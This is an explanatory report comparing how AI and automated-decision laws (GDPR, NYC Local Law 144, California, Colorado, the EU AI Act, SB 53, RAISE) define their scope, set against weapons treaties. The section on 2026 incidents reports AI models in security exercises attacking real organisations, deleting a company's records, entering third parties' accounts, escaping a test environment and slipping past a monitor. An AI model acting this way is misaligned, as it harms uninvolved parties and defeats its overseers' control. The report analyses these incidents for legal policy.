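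The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, while Parliament still had none (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees would largely keep the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft (summarised in MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*). None of these drafts changes the word "solely", and the 2018 wording applies until the two institutions agree on a text.

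### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced from July 2023, uses wording that seems to cover much more. It requires employers to commission a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers tools whose output serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making, which in ordinary English includes a program that ranks applicants for a recruiter.

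The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the phrase through its rules. A tool is covered only if the employer uses its score, ranking or other simplified output in one of these ways:

- the employer relies on the output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

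An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight therefore falls outside the second category. The rule also relies on a criterion's formal weight, which can differ from its actual influence. Suppose the score counts for 40% and the interview for 60%, both on a ten-point scale. If the software's scores run from 1 to 10 but interviewers give everyone a 7 or an 8, the software can change a candidate's total by up to 3.6 points and the interview by only 0.6. The employer need not commission an audit because the interview has the greater weight, even though the software largely determines the ranking.

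For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice for candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these numbers. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool has too little influence on decisions for the law to cover it. An outsider cannot tell which, because the company holds the evidence.

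The employer's discretion may also affect which audits the public sees. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Employers with worse results had a reason to reconsider whether the law covered them.

The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found separate failures by the city. The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line about hiring tools never reached it. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

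The department and the auditors applied the same definition to those companies, so it cannot explain why the department found one problem and the auditors found 17. The difference suggests weak enforcement. The definition helps explain why the auditors could call the cases only "potential", because a missing notice doesn't prove a violation unless someone establishes how the employer used the tool. Neither study shows how many of the 373 employers without a posted audit were exempt and how many were ignoring the law. To find out, the city would have to inspect their selection procedures. Better enforcement could expose employers who break the law, but it would not affect an employer who lawfully gives the software slightly less weight than the interview.

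### What a reviewer must do in California and Colorado

An early draft of rules from California's privacy regulator covered software whose output was a key factor in a human decision. The final rules, which state officials approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Companies must comply with the duties on automated decisions from January 2027.

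The rules say more precisely than Article 22 what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employee who approves a list without opening the files fails the second condition, and a junior employee who can only pass the result on fails the third. The test sets no minimum time for each case, and a company that meets all three conditions falls outside the rules on automated decisions even if its employees accept every recommendation the software makes.

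Colorado's 2024 AI Act instead applied its strictest duties to systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". Adding a careful reviewer does not take a system outside this capability test, because a recommendation can still change the reviewer's mind.

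The drawback of this definition is its breadth. A program that summarises application letters might alter the outcome by leaving out a qualification, though few people would call its summary an automated decision. The Act excluded systems meant for a "narrow procedural task", so part of the dispute became whether a system fit that exclusion. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and they appear to have replaced it before it took effect with a statute that starts in January 2027 and whose test is whether the technology materially influences a decision.

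The table applies the four tests to a recruiter who uses a ranking program. It uses Colorado's 2024 wording.

| What the recruiter does | EU | New York City | California | Colorado, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the program rejects candidates | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Approves every ranking unread | Covered, as a token review | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Reads each file but gives the ranking most weight | Arguable after SCHUFA | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
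| Reads each file and treats the ranking as a minor factor | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the ranking could alter the outcome |

### Do reviewers correct the software?

Laws that exempt decisions with human involvement assume that a competent reviewer will catch the software's mistakes, but experiments give some reason to doubt this. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job candidates across 1,526 scenarios, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Some could still be influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor. The study was conducted online and participants had no real vacancy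 to fill, so professional recruiters might do better.

Professional experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but perhaps not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong, while the accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%. All of them could interpret the suggestion, had the image in front of them and were free to disagree, so they would probably have satisfied all three of California's conditions. Those conditions can exclude a reviewer who ignores the evidence, but a reviewer who examines it may still defer to a wrong suggestion.

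People sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls about suspected child abuse in an American county. A technical fault had caused their software to display some miscalculated risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They had information from the call and from official records, which gave them an independent basis for doubting the score. A recruiter who sees only a ranking and a name has no such information. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* adds that a tool can determine the outcome by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view, so that the recruiter never sees the people most affected.

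European regulators will soon have to judge such arrangements. Privacy Track, a compliance vendor, reports that they have chosen automated recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027, and it advises employers to record how often reviewers depart from the software's advice. That rate is useful but easy to misread, because it counts good and bad changes alike. Suppose software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. One reviewer corrects 30 of them, leaving 20 errors, while another changes 30 recommendations that were right, leaving 80. Both depart from the advice in 3% of cases. A regulator would learn more by having the employer insert some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer corrects.

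## The definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act

The scope of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, depends mainly on the kind of software, while laws on automated decisions apply when a decision is made about a person. Apart from its separate rules on general-purpose models, the Act applies to a program only if it meets the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1).

### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

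The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements. An element does not have to be present both while developers build the system and while people use it.

| Element | Required? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A "machine-based system" | Yes | Anything that does not compute, such as a sundial |
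| "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Yes | Tools that a person operates entirely by hand |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | No | Nothing |
| Has objectives, "explicit or implicit" | Yes | Very little, because a goal can be deduced from behaviour |
| "Infers" from its input how to generate outputs | Yes | Programs that only follow rules written by people |
| Outputs "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes | Very little, because "such as" leaves the list open |
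| Outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments" | Yes | Very little, because data flows count as an environment |

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets no minimum above zero. Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, requires only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". According to the Commission, a program meets this requirement if it produces its output by itself, even if a person types in every input. A pocket calculator and the fuse of a pressure mine would both meet this requirement. The UN characterization of autonomous weapons requires much more independence.

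The Act says that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which means that it may keep learning while people use it. Because the word "may" makes this optional, a spam filter that stopped learning before its release is still an AI system. The Act thus avoids the mistake of China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons, which required learning. But since only some AI systems are adaptive, the phrase does not help to decide whether a particular program is an AI system.

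The definition therefore relies on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software. Recital 12 uses the word for both producing outputs from inputs and deriving models or algorithms from data. Ordinary software also does the first, so the second matters more, and it happens mainly while developers build the system. A spam filter infers in this second sense because it learned from labelled emails which features mark spam.

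The recital also includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", such as expert systems that draw conclusions from facts and rules supplied by specialists. Yet it excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", although people also write the rules of expert systems. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, objects that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could be said to infer. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the point. They classify early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, then mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

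### From a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly by listing techniques in an annex. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), the list included machine learning but also general statistical and optimisation methods. The main criticism was that it would have covered a lot of conventional software. Other critics feared that it would miss techniques not yet invented, and doubted that officials could update it fast enough.

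Both complaints can be true of the same list, because it can include old statistical methods that nobody needs to regulate and still omit later inventions, as "automatic contact mines" omitted magnetic ones. The Council, which represents the member states, removed the annex in a compromise draft and moved the techniques into two recitals. The machine learning techniques it named there included logistic regression, a statistical method that long predates the current AI boom and that the final Act does not name.

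The adopted wording comes largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose principles on AI are not binding. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces "varying levels of autonomy" to the OECD's 2019 definition, in which autonomy was a matter of degree. The OECD put those words in a separate sentence describing AI systems in general. The EU moved them into the definition itself, where they read like a condition, although almost every program meets it.

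According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, the Act follows international organisations in defining AI systems to provide legal certainty, international convergence, wide acceptance and room for technical change. Leaving room for technical change reduces legal certainty. A phrase such as "infers how to generate outputs" says little about how a system works, so it can cover techniques that do not exist yet, but a bank may be unable to tell whether its own software is covered.

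### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The Commission approved its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. They place four groups of software outside the definition:

- basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or charting last year's sales;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average;
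- systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, including some that use machine learning;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed formula.

The first group follows from the recital. The others are harder to justify, because they sometimes separate programs that do much the same thing. A machine learning model that predicts traffic on a satellite network so that the operator can allocate bandwidth is outside the definition, while one that predicts electricity consumption from smart meters and weather forecasts is inside it. Both learn from past data to forecast demand, and both could use the same algorithm. According to the guidelines, the satellite model only improves the efficiency of an existing process, but that describes how the model is used, not whether it infers.

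The exclusion for simple prediction covers any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, this would exempt a large neural network that predicts no better than an average, so a company could escape the Act because its product worked badly. The Commission probably meant to exclude only simple software. But the text makes coverage depend on how well a system works, which is also the defect in South Africa's phrase "positively identify" for autonomous weapons.

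The most disputed passage is paragraph 42 of the guidelines, which mentions "linear or logistic regression methods" among established optimisation methods. It says that the excluded models "have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin points out that this contradicts Recital 12, which states that the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing. It is also unclear whether the paragraph excludes regression models themselves or only systems that make such methods run faster. The guidelines suggest that many years of use are a sign that a system is basic, but a method's age is a poor guide to the harm it can do, for example to someone who is refused a mortgage.

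### Two credit scorecards

Logistic regression estimates the probability of an event, such as a borrower failing to repay. The model multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Developers set the formula in advance and estimate the weights from past data. Lenders often convert the weights into a scorecard that gives points for each of the borrower's answers.

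Poretschkin built two such scorecards from the same public records of 150,000 borrowers. On both, 20 extra points double the odds that a borrower will repay. An algorithm chose which facts to use on the first card and where to divide incomes into bands, while people made those choices for the second after studying tables of past defaults. Logistic regression then set the weights on both cards.

| | Automated card | Manual card |
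|---|---|---|
| Income bands | 8, set by an algorithm | 5, set by people |
| Points for one recent late payment | −13 | −14 |
| Points for a monthly income of 4,000 | −3 | −2 |
| Total for these two facts | −16 | −16 |
| Chance of ranking a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| AI system, if regression alone does not count | Probably | Probably not |

The last row uses Poretschkin's scale, which grades systems by how much the data shape them. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, the data only set the weights in a fixed formula, and at level 2 they also select among options that people listed beforehand. At level 3, the data determine part of the structure, as when an algorithm draws the income bands, and at level 4 they determine the features the system works with, as in a neural network. The automated card is at level 3 and the manual card is at level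 1.

If paragraph 42 excludes ordinary regression, the legal threshold lies above level 1, and only the automated card is clearly an AI system. But one can also argue that fitting weights to data already "derives" a model from it, which would make both cards AI systems. Poretschkin doesn't choose between these readings. The second follows the recital more closely, and it gives two applicants with the same points the same legal protection, regardless of who drew the income bands.

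The first reading would also be easy to exploit. In Poretschkin's analysis, the automated card stays at level 3 if an analyst merges two of the algorithm's bands, but replacing all the bands with hand-drawn ones removes that part of the inference. A bank that replaced the bands and chose the facts by hand could move its card to level 1 with almost no change in the scores.

Banks have lobbied to exclude logistic regression from the definition, according to MLex's *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*. In November 2025, banking supervisors at the European Central Bank said there was "no clarity yet" on whether the definition covers it. Meanwhile, the European Banking Authority's *Special topic* lists regression analysis among the "AI methods" that banks use.

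According to the consultancy iason, the ECB proposed instead, in an opinion of March 2026, that regression models for credit scoring should generally not count as high-risk, because they are transparent and well established. This would exempt the models from certain duties without changing the definition of AI. Whether or not lenders deserve the exemption, it is better to put it there than in the definition, because legislators could debate the risks of credit scoring directly instead of arguing about the meaning of "infers".

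### A broad definition with narrower duties

The Ottawa Convention bans any mine that meets its definition of an anti-personnel mine. Meeting the AI Act's definition of an AI system has far milder consequences. The Act prohibits a few practices and imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems. For some other systems, it requires disclosure that they are AI or that they generated certain content. The Commission says the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements at all. This is slightly overstated, since Article 4 requires every provider and professional user of AI to promote knowledge of AI among its staff, but most systems are not subject to the Act's more burdensome requirements.

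Under this structure, defining AI too narrowly is usually a worse error than defining it too broadly. If Article 3(1) covers a harmless program, its maker usually has to do little to comply, but if the definition misses a dangerous program, none of the Act's rules on AI systems applies, however the program is used. Legislators therefore had good reason to define AI broadly and make finer distinctions afterwards. Austria also favoured this approach for autonomous weapons.

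For a use on the high-risk list, however, the definition can still determine whether the high-risk duties apply. Annex III lists systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, but the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems confirms that a system must first meet the definition in Article 3(1). A lender whose scorecard is not an AI system has none of these duties, even though the scorecard affects borrowers in the same way as an AI system would. The most direct remedy would be to attach the duties to credit scoring, whatever method the lender uses. That fits Schuett's view that regulation should not depend on a definition of AI.

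The second step depends mostly on the system's intended purpose. A system is high-risk if the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents present a listed use as part of that purpose. Adding a human reviewer does not change this, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt them from the Act's duties. If a recruiter reads every file, the hiring decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the software that ranks the candidates normally remains high-risk.

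The draft guidelines are meant to stop providers from avoiding the purpose test through careful wording. If a provider markets a system for general use without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. The draft is weaker on the exception for detecting financial fraud, which applies if fraud detection is the system's "main intended use", even if a lender also uses the output to assess creditworthiness. This wording raises the same difficulty as "primarily designed" in the 1996 mines protocol. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

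The Act's military exclusion also depends on purpose. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems so far as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A loitering munition that recognises tanks could easily meet the definition in Article 3(1), but the Act does not regulate it. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers the civilian use of navigation software that a company sells to both an army and a parcel service.

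The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the digital omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 3(1) and the military exclusion unchanged. It postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery to August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", whose presence can make a system high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, but one whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose.

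The same regulation added a prohibition that combines purpose and capability. Providers may not market systems intended to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or systems that lack reasonable safeguards and whose design or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The second part covers image generators whose makers never intended this use, which a test of purpose alone would miss. Because it exempts generators with effective safeguards, this part is also narrower than a test of capability alone, which would cover every generator that could produce such images.

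### How the Act applies to AI agents

The Act does not define AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps by taking actions such as running code or making purchases. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this a deliberate choice to regulate systems rather than particular designs, and conclude that an agent meets every element of Article 3(1). The European Commission agrees in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", but calls its views "only preliminary".

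That conclusion is sound but not very informative about agents in particular. Nannini and colleagues note that "varying levels of autonomy" includes both an agent that asks its user to confirm each action and one that never asks for confirmation. It also includes a spam filter. The definition doesn't distinguish among the three, so any difference in how the Act treats them has to come from the duties it imposes.

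Those duties depend mainly on what the agent is for. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applications as high-risk because recruitment is listed in Annex III. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software is not normally high-risk, though it has transparency duties and sometimes duties under cybersecurity law. Yet the coding agent may be able to delete a company's records, while the recruitment agent may only sort files. The high-risk list covers sensitive areas of life reasonably well, but it does not measure what a system can do without human approval. The Commission does consider autonomy and access to tools when it decides whether an agent's underlying general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, but that classification otherwise depends largely on training compute.

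An agent's purpose can also be hard to determine. If a company sells an agent for "any office task" and does not exclude recruitment, the agent would be high-risk from the start under the draft guidelines, even if most customers only used it to book meetings. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having one agent read job applications, another score them and a third write the rejections.

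Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* calls for technical standards that explicitly cover agents, including how a person can oversee them. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts during use in ways its provider cannot trace. Adaptiveness is optional in the definition, but it may determine whether a company can lawfully sell such an agent.

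## Computing thresholds and unsupervised conduct in frontier AI laws

The EU AI Act mostly classifies AI systems by their intended purpose. That works poorly for a general-purpose model, which may write both letters and computer code, so the Act classifies the most powerful of these models mainly by how much computation went into training them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do the same. Both state laws also describe dangerous conduct by a model that no human is supervising, and incidents disclosed in 2026 test that wording.

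### Training compute as a substitute for capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform while adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A common estimate for a language model is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations.

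Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer knows its computing budget in advance, however, and models with more training compute have tended to be more capable. Only rich companies can afford the largest training runs. That expense mattered in California, where the legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

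Training compute measures only what went into a model, whereas the missile regime's limits on range and payload apply to what an aircraft can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so over time a fixed threshold misses models as capable as those it first covered. Training compute is also hard for outsiders to check because the number of operations is in the developer's records, while an inspector can count the submunitions in a shell.

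### Two thresholds, 10^26 and 10^25

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks, so a model built only to forecast the weather falls outside the law however much computation its training used. RAISE uses the same definitions (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026).

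The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and it serves as evidence of a model's capability, whereas the state laws make compute part of the definition. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", and Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as benchmark results.

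| | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Effect | The model is a frontier model | The law presumes high-impact capabilities |
| Later training | Counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Counts work to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the creation of synthetic data |
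| Computation in use | Does not count | Does not count |
| Powerful model below the threshold | Not covered | Covered if the Commission designates it |

Because later training counts toward the threshold, a company can't avoid it by splitting one long training run into two short ones. The result is less clear when two companies share the work. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But the state laws impose their duties on a "frontier developer", meaning someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Neither company has used that much itself, so the model arguably has no frontier developer. A court could avoid this by counting the first company's operations as the second's.

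The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines proposed a rule of thumb that a company modifying someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The second company added about 22%, so it would not take on those duties. The first would already have duties because its model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

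The first version of RAISE, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. It classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if its training compute cost more than $5 million. Neither the current text nor SB 53 includes this rule, although distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability with far fewer operations.

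### A model just below the line

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations that solves a certain difficult task in 5% of attempts is not a frontier model under California law. If its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning and the success rate rises to 20%, the model crosses the compute threshold, as the drafters intended.

Now suppose the developer leaves the model unchanged but lets it try the task 50 times and uses a program to check the answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This is a much larger gain, but the training compute is still 9 × 10^25, so the model remains outside the state laws. The EU presumption would already cover this model, but a model trained with just under 10^25 could gain ability in the same way without triggering it.

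A legislature could hardly set a threshold that counts the computation a model uses when it runs, because each customer uses a different amount. But it could require tests that allow the model a generous amount. The first version of RAISE did something similar. It made developers examine whether a model could become more dangerous if "executed with increased computational resources", but this duty applied only to models already above a threshold, and the current text omits it.

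### Who can change the thresholds

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether a developer could tell in advance that the law will apply and whether outsiders could verify that it does. Only the Legislature can adopt a change, and ordinary California statutes take effect the following January, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would not normally change the law before 2028.

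Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish recommended updates each year from 2028. The office can make rules to implement the Act, but the 10^26 threshold is written into the statute, so changing it requires another statute. A bill introduced in May, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have the office set minimum safety standards but would not change the threshold.

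The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is the fastest of the three procedures, but the Commission could use it to raise the threshold under pressure from industry without a parliamentary vote in favour. California's yearly review is slower, but it is harder to skip than the single review planned for the 1907 rules on sea mines.

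### The texts in force in late 2026

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the first version of RAISE on 19 December 2025 and its replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) lists 19 March as the first version's effective date, so it may have been in force for about eight days. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still showed that date in October. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

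Congress had considered overriding these laws but had not done so by early December 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After the November elections, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicted that the patchwork of state laws would continue but could be followed by a federal standard.

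### What the laws say about autonomy

SB 53 is built around "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of conduct. One is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the other two concern autonomy:

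- "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The current version of RAISE repeats these words. The December 2025 version instead required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The two tests can give opposite results, because a model can carry out a request with nobody watching or do something unrequested in front of a supervisor.

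Neither law defines "meaningful". California's rules on automated decisions list what a human reviewer must do, but SB 53 has no such list.

### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Whether the law covers these cases also depends on the models' training compute, which the following analysis assumes exceeded 10^26 operations.

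**Was the conduct requested?** The testers asked for an attack on a simulated target, but their prompts did not state which systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and in its written reasoning it treated the company as part of the task. That resembles a weapon that correctly follows its instructions to attack tanks and hits a tractor. An internal research model entered the accounts of unrelated third parties, which is harder to describe as requested. The old New York clause would miss all four cases if a request covers every step towards the goal, but would include them if a request covers only the exercise the testers described.

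The second reading is better, because otherwise a broad instruction would authorise almost anything. Its drawback is that an AI agent fixing a bug takes many small steps that nobody specifically requested, and the clause would be unworkable if each one needed a report. The requirement of evidence of increased risk would have excluded most of these steps.

These runs probably lacked meaningful oversight, if that means someone was following the model's actions closely enough to intervene. That test makes more sense than asking whether someone could have stopped the model, since hardly any conduct by a company's own model would count as unsupervised under the weaker test. People designed the exercises and could have stopped them, but each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turns between the model's actions. Anthropic found the incidents later by searching its records,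 and one from January was not discovered until August.

Automatic monitoring does not obviously change the answer, since the statute refers to "human" oversight. It also might not have worked here. When Anthropic later ran one new type of monitor on the records, the monitor missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated.

The models in Anthropic's evaluations acted outside the intended boundary, but through an opening that people had left by mistake. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight or conceal evidence. The models had escaped control, but in ordinary English they had not evaded it. The word "evade" fits OpenAI's models better, since they had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts.

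**Was there enough harm?** Anthropic describes real damage, including the deletion of a company's records, but no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in losses. This matters because SB 53 requires a report, within 15 days, only of a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- access to or theft of a model's parameters that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
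- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

On the natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm reaches the statutory scale. The last category, deception aimed at the developer, needs no actual harm, but Anthropic's findings give little support for placing the conduct in it. SB 53 therefore probably did not require any of the four incidents to be reported, even though at least some were unsupervised cyberattacks of the kind it describes. Large developers must still address catastrophic risk in their published safety frameworks, and incidents like these would be relevant evidence.

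SB 53 had already failed to cover the OpenAI case, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), but such an order cannot amend the statute's definitions.

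The gap comes from using the same harm threshold for two purposes. A high threshold makes sense for deciding which risks a company must plan for. But the legislature also wanted reports to alert officials to "ongoing and emerging risks", and a warning is most useful before 50 people have died. The first version of New York's law would probably have required developers to report these incidents, either as unrequested behaviour or as a "critical failure" of technical controls. Its replacement gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but adopts California's narrower list of reportable incidents.

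## What the weapons definitions share, and how far they apply to software

California's and New York's frontier AI laws combine a numerical threshold with descriptions of unsupervised conduct. Weapons negotiators had already used both methods, and the table compares their choices in eight instruments.

| Instrument | Trigger words | Test | Human's part | Exclusions | What escaped | Caught by accident | Repair |
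|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mines, 1907 | "automatic", "contact" | Type of fuse; "sole object" in one rule | Nobody controls the mine | Floating mines that become harmless within an hour | Magnetic and acoustic mines, on a literal reading | No clear case | Manuals and arguments from custom |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | "unmanned", "self-propelled" | How it flies, and that it delivers weapons | Nobody on board | None in the definition | No clear case | Armed drones, on Russia's reading | None; START I used "missile" in 1991 |
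| Missile regime, 1987 | 500 kg carried for 300 km | Capability | Nobody on board | Crewed aircraft | Crewed aircraft with the same reach, deliberately | Drones with no nuclear role | American reinterpretation |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Causing permanent blindness | "specifically designed" | Not mentioned | Incidental blinding | Rangefinders that can blind | No clear case | Precautions for all lasers, in the same protocol |
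| Landmines, 1996 | "presence, proximity or contact" | "primarily designed" | None once the mine is armed | Mines launched from under 500 metres, for some rules | Dual-purpose mines, arguably | No clear case | Statements by some parties |
| Ottawa Convention, 1997 | The same words | "designed" | The victim sets it off, not an operator | Anti-handling devices on anti-vehicle mines | Anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses, on the British reading | Claymores packed with tripwires, on a literal reading | State practice; some national laws |
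| Cluster munitions, 2008 | "disperse or release" submunitions | "designed", with limits on number and weight | Not mentioned | Sensor-fuzed munitions that meet five conditions, and others | None yet; drones that search for hours might | No clear case | None |
| UN characterization, 2026 | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "capable of" | No intervention by a human operating it | Attacks on targets that people have chosen | Weapons with token human approval | Defensive guns already in service, arguably | Open to later changes |

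### Patterns in the wording

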